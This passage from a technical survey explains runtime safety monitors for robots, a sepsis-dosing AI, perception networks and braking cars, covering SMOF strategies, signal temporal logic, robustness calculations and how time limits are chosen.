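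Suppose the monitor can only brake. The safe strategy is then to brake whenever the speed enters the margin, whatever the arm is doing. The robot never violates the invariant, but it also never drives fast with its arm folded, which is perfectly safe. The strategy fails the permissiveness requirement, and SMOF rejects it. Once the monitor can also lock a folded arm in place, SMOF finds one strategy that meets both requirements:

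| Speed | Arm folded | Arm extended |
|---|---|---|
| Below the margin | Safe, no intervention | Safe, no intervention |
| Within the margin | Warning, lock the arm | Warning, brake |
| At or above the limit | Warning, lock the arm | Catastrophic |

SMOF's universal permissiveness requirement, AG(EF(s)), can also be too strict. 4MOB must not enter prohibited zones, and its monitor can respond only with a full stop. Once stopped near a zone, the robot cannot drive away by itself, so the states far from the zone are no longer reachable and SMOF finds no solution. Masson switched to the weaker EF(s), which requires only that each state be reachable from the starting state. SMOF then returned the obvious strategy of stopping near the zone, and a person has to move the robot before it can continue. Masson's later additions to SMOF let engineers specify which states the robot needs for its tasks,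 which is a better test of usefulness than requiring every state to stay reachable or weakening the requirement for every state.

The collision invariant was the most difficult. To measure a runway lamp, the robot has to pass its light sensor just above the lamp, so it normally works in warning states. If a full stop is the only intervention, the safe strategy stops the robot near every obstacle, and it never measures a lamp. The solution was to add a laser sensor that tells low obstacles from high ones, and an intervention that prevents the robot from steering towards the lamps. The resulting strategy stops the robot for high obstacles, which might be people, and restricts its steering for low ones, which Masson assumed to be stationary.

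That result came from a model with a single obstacle and 16 warning states. A more realistic model with several obstacles had 94, which allows more than 10^56 combinations of the two interventions. The thorough search did not finish in a realistic time, and a faster one ran for four minutes and found nothing. Masson then wrote the strategy by hand, based on the smaller model, and NuSMV was able to check it and confirm that it was safe and universally permissive.

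Four of the six invariants Masson examines for the two robots had no acceptable strategy under the initial requirements. The engineer cannot tell from a failed search whether to add a sensor, add an intervention or relax a requirement.

### Rules that conflict

SMOF handles each invariant separately to keep the models small, so two strategies can each be correct alone but dangerous together. Masson gives the example of a car with one rule to brake when it is too close to the car ahead and another to speed up when the car behind is too close. In dense traffic both conditions can hold at once, and the car cannot obey both rules.

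To look for such conflicts, the engineer merges the models. The speed invariant for 4MOB divides speed into three classes, while the collision invariant only distinguishes stopped from moving. The merged model has four classes: stopped, moving below the margin, within the margin, and at or above the limit. When one rule triggers an intervention, the merged model applies its effects to all the invariants. For each pair of incompatible interventions i and j, NuSMV then checks

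AG ¬(i ∧ j)

which means that the monitor never triggers both at once. NuSMV also checks permissiveness again, because an intervention for one invariant may block states that the robot needs under another.

The four strategies for 4MOB passed the model checker, which easily detects crude contradictions, such as increasing and decreasing the same variable. The engineer has to list any less obvious pairs. Strategies can also overlap without conflicting. When a person is in front of 4MOB and a lamp is beside it, the monitor has to stop the robot and restrict its steering at the same time, because the lamp may be closer than the braking distance.

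### Dosing advice for sepsis

A predicate can also apply to advice, but it must then combine the recommendation with the condition of the person it concerns. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) wrote such predicates for the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. The AI Clinician is a model trained by reinforcement learning on hospital records. For patients with sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure, it recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

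Doctors do not agree on the right doses for sepsis, so Festor and colleagues defined doses that are clearly wrong. They used the literature and expert clinicians' opinions to describe four scenarios in which a patient gets far too much or too little of a treatment. They counted how often clinicians had made such decisions in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. Pressures in the table are in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart.

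| Scenario | Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Times the condition occurred | Hazardous decisions by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | More than 0.65 µg/kg of vasopressor a minute | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | Mean arterial pressure at most 55 and central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
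| D | Mean arterial pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15 and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

Across all 984,269 data points, Festor and colleagues report 21,489 hazardous decisions by clinicians, or 2.2%. The AI Clinician would have made 20,079 for the same patients. The model did better than the clinicians in scenarios A, B and D, and the difference in C was not statistically significant. The clinicians' counts for the four scenarios add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the reported total. Some decisions may fall under two scenarios, or the addition may be wrong.

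Festor and colleagues then retrained the model with a penalty for each hazardous decision. The number of hazardous recommendations fell to 18,929, 12% below the clinicians' total. The model's estimated performance dropped from 99.5 to 90 on a scale where the clinicians scored about 0, partly because the score now included the penalties.

The retrained model still recommended thousands of treatments that its developers had defined as hazardous. A monitor that applied the same four predicates to every recommendation would catch all of them, because those predicates define the hazard. It makes more sense for the monitor to show a warning and ask the doctor to confirm the dose than to block the recommendation automatically. Clinicians made the "hazardous" decision in more than half of the cases in scenario A, often for patients who were otherwise relatively well, and they may have known something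 the predicate leaves out. Some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure, and some dying patients whose low blood pressure doctors had chosen not to treat probably remained in the data.

The thresholds are also debatable, since medicine has no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure. Festor and colleagues sensibly repeated their comparison over a range of cut-offs. They did not assess whether patients fared worse after decisions that met the definitions, so the counts measure how often clinicians and models break the rules, not how much harm they do.

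The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* lists testing the system in safe settings before clinical use among the project's objectives. In a later simulation, 38 intensive-care doctors prescribed fluids and vasopressors before and after seeing AI recommendations, some of which were deliberately unsafe. Most doctors promptly rejected the unsafe advice, and many asked for a senior colleague's opinion. This is encouraging for a design in which the doctor has the final say, though doctors who know they are in a study may be more alert than at the end of a night shift.

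### When the monitor cannot observe the hazard

Scenario C is meant to protect patients with too little blood volume. No variable in the records measures blood volume directly, so Festor and colleagues used central venous pressure, which they call a poor proxy but the closest one available. Experts chose this proxy, whereas *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring* (Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues, 2025) describes how to learn a substitute rule from simulated data.

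In one of two driving examples, a car follows another using a camera. The safety rule requires the true distance between them to always stay between 5 and 15 metres. A simulator provides this distance, but the car has only camera images and what its software computes from them. The software can misinterpret dark objects by the road, so the car may steer towards a black box and hit it.

Ideally, a substitute rule would accept a sequence of observations only if every situation that could have produced it was safe. Nesterini and colleagues point out that such a rule would reject almost everything, because nearly any set of images is compatible with some dangerous situation. They look instead for a rule that makes few errors on the situations that actually occur:

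1. They run the simulation many times and use the true distance to label each run safe or unsafe.
2. They remove the last 100 time steps of each run, so that the rule has to predict the violation before it happens.
3. A search program tries out short formulas on the observable variables. It changes them at random and tends to keep changes that reduce the number of missed violations and false alarms.
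4. They repeat the search to get ten formulas and combine their results, giving more weight to formulas that a run satisfies or violates by a wide margin.

One of the learned formulas requires the number of black pixels in the camera image to stay below 37.6 from some point after step 321. An engineer reading this can guess why it works, since a large black area suggests that the car is too close to something dark. They can also see how it might fail, for instance at night.

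Together, the ten formulas detected an average of 53 of the 69 unsafe runs among 400 test runs, and about 95% of their alarms were correct. In the other example, where a car must change lanes to avoid traffic cones, they detected 96% of the unsafe runs, but about one alarm in five was false. Two older methods labelled every run of the car-following example safe. They were right 83% of the time but detected no violations, so accuracy alone is a poor way to judge a monitor when violations are rare.

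The car-following formulas missed 16 unsafe runs. They had to use variables the car can observe instead of the true distance, and they had to predict the violation 100 steps ahead, so the misses can't be attributed to the substitute variables alone. A missed run looks the same as a safe one in the monitor's output. The error rate may be higher on a real road. In the test, each recording ended exactly 100 steps before the end of the run, but on the road nobody knows in advance when a crash is 100 steps away. The monitor therefore has to evaluate the rule repeatedly, and each evaluation could raise a false alarm. Both examples are simulations, and Nesterini and colleagues expect more noise in the real world.

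The timing of the warning also matters. With only 50 steps removed, the formulas correctly predicted every outcome in the traffic-cone example, but Nesterini and colleagues suspect that this leaves too little time to avoid the crash.

### Predicates on images

Some conditions are easier to show than to express with variables, such as "the gripper is holding the object". Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, let an engineer define such a condition with reference images. A neural network called an encoder converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers, in such a way that similar scenes get similar lists. The predicate is true when the current camera image is close enough to one of the reference images:

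min d(z, z_ref) ≤ ε

Here z is the embedding of the current image, z_ref is the embedding of a reference image, d is a distance between embeddings, and ε is a threshold. In one example the reference images show an object the robot has not grasped, and ε is 0.409. Over four time steps the distance rises from 0.327 to 0.374, then 0.403, then 0.427. The predicate holds for the first three steps and fails at the fourth, when the robot grasps the object.

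The value 0.409 has no physical meaning, so the threshold has to be set using labelled examples. Kapoor and colleagues either choose the value that best balances misses and false alarms, or use a statistical method called conformal prediction to limit the misses. With their settings, conformal prediction guarantees at least a 90% chance that the predicate detects every relevant image in a new run, if new runs resemble the ones used for calibration. A change of lighting or camera could void the guarantee without any visible sign.

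They first tested the method on a simulated vehicle whose true position was known. For the predicate "the vehicle has reached the goal", conformal prediction raised the share of relevant images detected from 83% to 93%, while the share of detections that were correct fell from 87% to 79%. The results were less convincing for "the vehicle is too close to the obstacle", the predicate a safety monitor would need. About three in ten detections were false, and the share of relevant images detected went from 94% to 92% with conformal prediction.

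Kapoor and colleagues also tried the method on five recordings of real robot arms. It agreed with the correct labels on 94% of images on average and got the order of the steps right in four recordings. Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images, agreed on only 57%, but this was a small version of a 2024 model, so the result is weak evidence about what newer models could do. The correct labels came from the gripper's position sensor, so an ordinary predicate on that sensor would have been simpler for these tasks. The method has yet to be shown to work on conditions that no sensor measures.

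The errors are also harder to predict than those of the learned driving rules. An engineer can read a formula about black pixels and predict where it will go wrong, but cannot do the same with a distance between embeddings. Kapoor and colleagues list this as a limitation. The method also depends on the encoder separating the scenes that matter. In the fifth recording, different steps of the task produced similar embeddings, and the monitor got their order wrong. If a safe scene and a dangerous one have nearly the same embedding, no threshold can separate them reliably.

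## Writing rules in signal temporal logic

A predicate such as v < vmax is true or false at one moment. The stopping rule for the braking car allows 3 seconds to stop, so its formula needs operators that refer to later moments. Two of these, G and F, already appeared alongside A and E in the formulas Masson checked with NuSMV. A monitor checks only one trace, not many possible futures, so it doesn't need A and E, but it does need time limits in seconds.

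Maler and Ničković introduced signal temporal logic (STL) in 2004. It combines time limits with predicates on signals, which are quantities that change over time, such as a speed or a voltage. STL extends metric temporal logic, an older language that has time limits but only true-or-false variables. *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2018) reports that researchers have since applied STL to analog circuits, robots, control systems and biochemistry.

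### The operators

The whole grammar of STL fits on one line, which lists four ways to build a formula φ:

φ ::= μ | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ U[p,q] φ₂

The symbol μ stands for a predicate, ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". U means "until". The formula φ₁ U[p,q] φ₂ is true at time t if φ₂ is true at some moment between t + p and t + q, and φ₁ is true at every moment from t up to then. (Published versions differ slightly on the end points.) The remaining operators are abbreviations:

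- **Or:** φ₁ ∨ φ₂ means ¬(¬φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂).
- **If-then:** φ₁ → φ₂ means ¬φ₁ ∨ φ₂.
- **Eventually:** F[p,q] φ means true U[p,q] φ, so φ is true at some moment in the interval.
- **Always:** G[p,q] φ means ¬F[p,q] ¬φ, so there is no moment in the interval at which φ is false.

Without an interval, G and F cover the rest of the trace. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first moment. Safety rules therefore usually begin with G, which extends them to every later moment.

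Formulas can contain other formulas, and this is how STL expresses more complicated timing. In one of Maler and Ničković's examples, a trigger disturbs a signal x. Within 600 time units, x has to settle between −1 and 1 and then stay there for at least 300. The formula is

G(↑trigger → F[0,600] G[0,300] (−1 < x ∧ x < 1))

where ↑ marks the moment at which a true-or-false variable becomes true. The inner G requires 300 uninterrupted units of calm. The F in front of it allows up to 600 units before that calm period begins.

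A formula may refer to moments after a recorded trace ends. Bartocci and colleagues treat "eventually" as false if the event has not happened by the end of the trace, and "always" as true if nothing has gone wrong by then. A car that enters a dangerous situation a tenth of a second before the recording stops can therefore violate a braking rule even though it still had time to brake.

### Robustness

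A true-or-false verdict doesn't show how close a trace came to breaking the rule. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) illustrate this with a rule that whenever a signal drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units. Two signals satisfy the rule, but one barely does, and a little random noise makes it fail.

Fainekos and Pappas therefore defined robustness for metric temporal logic, a number that is positive when a trace satisfies a formula and negative when the trace violates it. Donzé and Maler later applied the idea to STL and added a measure of how far a trace can shift in time without changing whether it satisfies the formula. In the table, ρ(φ) is the robustness of φ.

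| Formula | True at time t if | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| x < k | x is below k | k − x |
| x ≥ k | x is at least k | x − k |
| ¬φ | φ is false | −ρ(φ) |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | Both are true | The smaller of ρ(φ₁) and ρ(φ₂) |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | At least one is true | The larger of ρ(φ₁) and ρ(φ₂) |
| φ₁ → φ₂ | φ₁ is false or φ₂ is true | The larger of −ρ(φ₁) and ρ(φ₂) |
| G[p,q] φ | φ is true throughout the interval | The minimum of ρ(φ) over the interval |
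| F[p,q] φ | φ is true at some moment in the interval | The maximum of ρ(φ) over the interval |
| φ₁ U[p,q] φ₂ | φ₂ is true at some moment in the interval, and φ₁ is true until then | For each moment in the interval, the smaller of ρ(φ₂) at that moment and the lowest ρ(φ₁) before it; then the maximum of these |

*Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. A variable must always stay below 1.0 from time 0 to time 1, and its values are 0.5 and then 1.2. The margins are therefore 0.5 and −0.2. For an "always" rule, the robustness is the smallest margin, here −0.2, so the trace violates the rule by 0.2.

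Fainekos and Pappas proved that if a trace has robustness ε, any other trace that differs from it by less than |ε| at every moment gets the same verdict. A robustness of exactly 0 doesn't determine the verdict, because the signal lies on the boundary.

The true tolerance can be larger than the computed robustness. Suppose x stays at 0, and the rule requires x at every moment to lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the two ranges cover everything from −2 to 2, so x could move by almost 2 without breaking the rule. But 0 is only 1 away from the nearer edge of each range, and the robustness is the larger of these two distances, which is 1. An engineer can therefore rely on the robustness as a minimum tolerance, but not as an exact one.

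True-or-false variables have no distance to measure. Bartocci and colleagues define the robustness of a true variable as +∞ and of a false one as −∞. A rule about whether the controller sent a command can therefore be exact without giving a useful margin.

Robustness also helps with falsification, a kind of testing in which a program searches for inputs that make a system violate its rule. The program changes the inputs step by step, favoring changes that lower the robustness, until it becomes negative. True-or-false verdicts alone would not distinguish a near miss from a comfortable pass. Shi and colleagues applied this method to eight simulated systems controlled by neural networks. They first searched on an approximation of each network that took less computation to run, and their success rate was 83.5% higher than that of an established tool with the same number of trials.

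### From unsafe control actions to formulas

STPA describes types of unsafe control action in loose phrases, such as "too late" or "stopped too soon", so anyone writing them as formulas has to decide exactly what they mean. Petzold and von Hanxleden (2025), in *Safe Behavior Model Synthesis*, note that no official interpretation exists and propose one in linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL describes a run as a sequence of steps without measuring the time between them, and its operator X means "in the next step".

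They divide the third and fourth kinds into two each, making six kinds in total. In the table, K means that the context from the hazard analysis holds, and B means that the controller sends the command.

| Unsafe control action | LTL formula that rules it out | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Given when it should not be | G(K → ¬B) | No command while the context holds |
| Not given | G((¬K ∧ X K) → X((B R K) ∧ F B)) | Once the context begins, the command comes before it ends |
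| Too late | G(¬K → X(K → B)) | The command comes in the first step of the context |
| Too early | G((¬K ∧ X K) → ¬B) | No command in the step before the context begins |
| Lasts too long | G((K ∧ B) → X(¬K → ¬B)) | The command ends when the context ends |
| Stops too soon | G((K ∧ B) → X(¬B → ¬K)) | The command continues while the context holds |

R means "release", and B R K requires K to continue at least until B occurs. The formulas for missing and late commands also need an extra clause for a context that already holds in the first step.

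Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had earlier interpreted "not given" more strictly, requiring the command in every step in which the context holds. Petzold and von Hanxleden object that this also covers late commands and early releases. Under their own formula, one command at any time before the context ends is enough. A car that brakes only for a single step at the last moment satisfies that formula but violates their formula for late commands. Their formula for early commands checks only the last step before the context begins, so a short burst of braking two steps earlier passes.

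Petzold and von Hanxleden use the formulas to generate a controller. They tried this with a simplified cruise control on two LEGO robots, one following the other, and with a model of two trains that meet and dock on a single track. The robots behaved safely in the tested scenarios. These trials show that the generated programs work, but they did not test whether other safety analysts would accept the six interpretations, which is left for future evaluation.

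Steps are an awkward unit of time for a monitor. "Too late" here means later than the first step, and no real brake can respond by then if a step lasts a millisecond. An engineer can allow 0.3 seconds in LTL by listing the permitted steps. At ten steps a second, this takes four alternatives (now, or one, two or three steps later). At a hundred steps a second it takes 31, and the formula has to change whenever the sampling rate does. In STL the limit is written F[0, 0.3]. STL predicates also contain numbers, whereas LTL has only labels such as "braking distance". Robustness can be calculated only because the predicates contain numbers.

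The next table uses STL to apply the approach to the braking car. The formulas are illustrative, with invented limits, and other interpretations are possible. The variable c is the time to collision in seconds, a is the deceleration in metres per second squared, b is true while the controller sends a brake command, and "clear" is true when nothing is ahead.

| Unsafe control action | Braking example | STL formula that rules it out |
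|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | No brake command before the predicted impact | G(c < 1.5 → F[0, 1.5] b) |
| Given when not needed | Braking begins while the object is far away | G(↑b → c ≤ 4) |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Hard braking comes too late | G(c < 1.5 → F[0, 0.3] (a ≥ 6)) |
| Stopped too soon | The brakes release while a collision is imminent | G((b ∧ c < 1.5) → (b U[0, 5] (c ≥ 1.5))) |
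| Lasts too long | The car keeps braking on an empty road | G(clear → F[0, 0.5] ¬b) |

Braking too early has no separate row because it is the same error here as braking when it is not needed. The rule for late braking tests the deceleration instead of the command, so it also fails when the command is on time but the brakes are slow.

The formula for releasing the brakes too soon is the only one that needs the "until" operator. Once the car starts emergency braking, it must keep braking until the time to collision is back to 1.5 seconds or more, which has to happen within 5 seconds. A stationary car facing a stationary object has no time to collision, so the software must set c to a large value. Otherwise the formula will fail even though the car has stopped safely.

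### One braking rule, step by step

The rule for late braking is

G(c < 1.5 → F[0, 0.3] (a ≥ 6))

Whenever the time to collision is below 1.5 seconds, the deceleration must reach 6 metres per second squared within 0.3 seconds. The next section explains where such a limit comes from and how long a monitor has to wait for the verdict. Suppose a monitor records two runs every 0.1 seconds, and in both runs the car keeps braking at 6.5 metres per second squared after the last entry.

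| Time (s) | c in both runs | a in the first run | a in the second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The calculation starts with the part inside the G. At each moment, an if-then formula is true if its condition is false or its response is true, so its robustness is the larger of two numbers:

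1. The first is the margin by which the condition is false. The predicate c < 1.5 has robustness 1.5 − c, and "not" reverses the sign, which gives c − 1.5.
2. The second is the margin of the response. The predicate a ≥ 6 has robustness a − 6, and "eventually" takes its maximum over the current moment and the next three.

At 0.1 seconds in the first run, the first number is 1.6 − 1.5 = 0.1. The decelerations from 0.1 to 0.4 seconds are 0, 1, 3 and 5, so the second number is 5 − 6 = −1. The result is the larger of the two, 0.1. At 0.2 seconds, the condition is true and the first number is −0.1. But the deceleration reaches 6.5 at 0.5 seconds, just within the time limit, so the second number and the result are both 0.5.

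| Time (s) | c − 1.5 | Best a − 6, first run | Result, first run | Best a − 6, second run | Result, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.3 | −3 | 0.3 | −5 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −1 | **0.1** | −3 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | **−0.1** |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

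G takes the minimum of each result column. The first run has a robustness of 0.1 and satisfies the rule. The second has −0.1 and violates it.

The 0.1 comes from a moment when the rule did not yet require braking. It is still a real margin, because if the time to collision at 0.1 seconds had been just over 0.1 lower, the condition would have been true one step earlier, and the car, which had reached only 5 by 0.4 seconds, would have been too late.

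### What the number means

The calculation compares 0.1 seconds with 0.5 metres per second squared, although these are different kinds of quantity. If the engineer records c in milliseconds and changes nothing else, the margin of 0.1 becomes 100. The first run's robustness is then 0.5, which comes from the brakes, and the second run's is −1. The signs and verdicts stay the same, but the sizes mean very little because they depend on the units.

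In *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) point out that this problem affects STL's standard robustness measure in general. They suggest dividing each signal and its threshold by a known operating range, so that the numbers have no units. If c normally runs up to 4 seconds and a up to 8 metres per second squared, the two runs have robustness values of 0.025 and −0.025, or plus and minus 2.5% of the range of c. Someone still has to choose the ranges, and a range of 2 seconds for c would double both values.

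Poor scaling can make a test program miss a danger. In one example from Shi and colleagues, a car must keep its heading within 90 degrees and stay less than 2 metres from the centre of the road. Without scaling, the margin in metres is never more than 2, so the heading cannot affect the minimum of the two margins until it is within 2 degrees of its limit. Even with good scaling, a search tends to find violations of whichever rule is easiest to break and miss violations of the others. Shi and colleagues' program therefore focuses on one rule at a time and sometimes picks one at random.

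Ordinary robustness also doesn't measure lateness. The second run has the same decelerations as the first, delayed by one step of 0.1 seconds. That delay was enough to break the rule, which nobody could have predicted from the first run's robustness. The second run's robustness of −0.1 is the amount by which c was below 1.5 when the rule first applied, not a tenth of a second of lateness. *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning* (Schön and Lindemann, 2026) proposes a measure of both how far the values can change and how far they can shift in time while still satisfying the rule.

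Sampling adds another uncertainty, because the calculation uses only the recorded moments and misses what the car does between them. If both quantities change in a straight line from one entry to the next, then in the first run c falls below 1.5 at 0.15 seconds and the deceleration reaches 6 at about 0.47 seconds. That is 0.32 seconds later, so the run that passed would have broken the rule.

Fainekos and Pappas give conditions under which a verdict on samples also holds for the continuous signal. Roughly, the signal must not change by more than the robustness between two samples, and there must be enough samples for the time limits in the formula. Here c changes by 0.2 in one step and the robustness is 0.1, so the first condition fails. The engineer can sample faster or make the limits in the formula slightly stricter than the real ones.

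STL cannot express some rules. Chalupa and colleagues give the example that, after a disturbance, a signal must return to its earlier value within ten time units. STL can compare a signal with a fixed number but cannot refer to a value the signal had earlier. Signal first-order logic, the language they work with, can do this but takes more computation. For a single rule, it is often simpler to use ordinary code to store the old value as an extra variable in the trace.

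### Passing for the wrong reason

The command and stopping rules for the braking car passed when the network overlooked a pedestrian, because their condition was never true. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. A rule that passes this way can have high robustness, which makes the pass look better than it is. If the time to collision stays at 10 seconds for a whole drive, the braking rule has a robustness of at least 8.5 even if the car has no brakes, compared with 0.1 for the car that braked in time.

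An engineer evaluating a set of traces should therefore count how often the context occurred and report the pass rate for those cases alone. A thousand passes are weak evidence about braking if the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds in only three of them. Before deployment, the engineer can also require test runs that satisfy F(c < 1.5), so that the rule applies at least once in each.

The same logic causes problems when the context is an assumption about the surroundings. Take the rule "if the road is dry, the car stops within 3 seconds". On a slightly damp road the condition is false, so the rule is satisfied however long the car takes to stop. *A Science of CPS Robustness* proposes a version of LTL with five truth values, one for true and the others for different degrees of false. These are meant to ensure that a small violation of the assumption permits only a small violation of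 the guarantee.

A correct formula can still give a wrong result if the detection it relies on is wrong. Suppose a pedestrian is 1.2 seconds away but the software calculates 3 seconds. The monitor evaluates c < 1.5 as false and reports that the car satisfies the rule.

Robustness protects against small errors of this kind. If tests show that the errors in time to collision and deceleration always stay below 0.1, each in its own unit, a robustness of at least 0.1 guarantees that the true values at the recorded moments would give the same verdict. Robustness does not protect against the detector missing a pedestrian entirely, because that error has no upper limit. Later rules handle uncertain signals by including probabilities.

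### FAME: STL rules for a pedestrian detector

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested STL-based rules on a neural network that detects pedestrians. Their framework, the Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment (FAME), is meant for cases where a network gives a wrong answer with high confidence and no error message. Engineers derive candidate rules from safety goals, try to break them with sensor faults, bad weather and hidden objects, then adjust the thresholds. Software turns the finished rules into a monitor.

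FAME has templates that connect ordinary sentences to formulas. The template for a timely response is G(C → F[0,Δt] R), which has the same form as the braking rule. One of Yang and Wang's examples is

G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) → F[0, 0.1] (conf > 0.8))

If an object is less than 30 metres away and the network classifies it as a pedestrian, the network's confidence must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds. A second template requires the confidence to stay above a threshold for a given share of the time. The STL grammar has no operator for counting, so the monitor stores the most recent results and counts them.

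The experiment used a rule of the second type. When the network classifies an object within 30 metres as a pedestrian, its confidence must be above 0.8 in at least 90% of camera frames while the object remains in a cone-shaped zone ahead of the car. The network was YOLOv4, an object detector from 2020, and the car drove in CARLA, a driving simulator. Yang and Wang ran 100 ordinary scenarios with clear visibility and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians.

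| | Ordinary scenarios | Difficult scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
| Network failed the requirement | About 1% (99% reliability reported) | 31 |
| Failures the monitor caught | Not reported separately | 29 (93.5%) |
| False alarms | 0 | Not reported |

The monitor needed less than 0.1% of the computing time the detector used, and under a megabyte of memory, which supports using such monitors in practice.

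The 93.5% is based on only 31 failures, so the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 79% to 99%. Yang and Wang calculate such a range for the false alarms and conclude that the true rate in ordinary scenarios is at most 3.6%. A rate of 3.6% would be far too high for a monitor that can trigger an emergency stop, because one in every 28 ordinary scenarios would end in a needless stop. A much larger test would be needed to rule that out.

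Yang and Wang counted a failure when the detector's output did not meet the requirement that the monitor was built to check. Their result therefore shows how well the monitor detects a broken requirement, but gives little evidence of how many collisions it would prevent. In one of the failures it caught, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian, and the network's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames and then recovered, though the network never lost the pedestrian. An alarm there may be a useful warning, but full braking in response could be the ghost braking that SMIRK's designers feared.

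In a more serious case, the car turned a corner into low sun and the network missed a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. Read literally, a rule about objects classified as pedestrians would pass vacuously once that classification disappeared. The monitor raised the alarm because it tracks objects over time and a nearby pedestrian had vanished without leaving the zone. This only works if the network has already detected the pedestrian at least once.

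The monitor missed two failures. In each, the network confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule did not apply because its condition, "is a pedestrian", evaluated to false, and the high confidence did not look unusual.

Yang and Wang also propose a rule that a real pedestrian must never be classified as a statue. Like SMIRK's miss-rate rule, it depends on knowing where the real pedestrians are, so it is mostly useful in simulated or recorded tests.

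Yang and Wang acknowledge that they tested one type of rule on one network in one simulator, and that FAME cannot catch a failure that no rule covers. They propose rules for medical imaging, industrial robots and power grids but have not yet tested them.

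## Choosing and evaluating time limits

The rule for late braking, G(c < 1.5 → F[0, 0.3] (a ≥ 6)), gives the car 0.3 seconds to reach a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared once the time to collision c drops below 1.5 seconds. These limits are illustrative. In a real system, engineers must derive the available time from the hazard and check that the monitor can return a verdict before that time runs out.

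### Four ways to write a time limit

An engineer can write the braking rule with the order of events alone or with a time limit in one of three forms:

| Form | Braking rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Order only | G(c < 1.5 → F (a ≥ 6)) | The car brakes hard at some later point |
| Limit on elapsed time | G(c < 1.5 → F[0, 0.3] (a ≥ 6)) | The car brakes hard within 0.3 seconds |
| Clock variable | G(w < 0.3) | The car has owed hard braking for less than 0.3 seconds |
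| Window of past observations | At every time t: if c was below 1.5 at t − 0.3, then a reached 6 at some moment from t − 0.3 to t | The car has braked hard since the danger began 0.3 seconds ago |

Almost any behaviour satisfies the order-only rule. A car that brakes ten seconds late satisfies it, and so does a car that never brakes and hits a wall, because the impact decelerates it by far more than 6 metres per second squared. A monitor also can't report a violation while the car is running, because the car might still brake.

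The other three rules give the same verdicts. The clock w starts when c drops below 1.5 without hard braking and returns to 0 when the deceleration reaches 6. An advantage of this form is that 0.3 − w is the time left in seconds, which ordinary robustness doesn't measure.

*Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Roop, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) builds such clocks from a counter by storing its value when an obligation begins and comparing that with the current value. The braking rule needs only one clock, because hard braking fulfils every open obligation at once. One of the paper's rules for a model of the heart requires the lower chambers to activate 180 to 240 milliseconds after the upper ones. Overlapping obligations under this rule need separate clocks, because a lower-chamber activation can be on time for one upper-chamber activation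 and too early for the next.

### From the hazard to the deadline

Favarò and Saleh (2016), in *Temporal Logic for System Safety Properties and Hazard Monitoring*, estimate the time left before an accident from how far the danger has advanced and how fast it is growing. Their example is a tank that is filling up:

time left = (maximum height − current height) / rate of rise

If the tank is 10 metres high and the liquid stands at 8 metres and rises by half a metre a minute, it will overflow in 4 minutes. Favarò and Saleh propose showing operators both the hazard level (here 80%) and the time left, because a nearly full tank that fills slowly can be less urgent than a half-empty one that fills fast.

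Time to collision is the same calculation with distance in place of height, and it has the same weakness of assuming that nothing changes. In a simulation by Kenwright, Roop and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL*, two cars drive at 20 metres per second with a gap of 26 metres, and the one in front brakes at 8 metres per second squared. When the braking starts, the gap is not yet shrinking, so the time to collision is infinite, yet the second car would crash about 2.6 seconds later if it kept its speed. For traffic that may brake, the deadline therefore has to be calculated from the worst plausible manoeuvre.

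Whatever the estimate, the system has to fit its whole response into the time available:

time from fault to hazard > sensing + detection + decision + actuation

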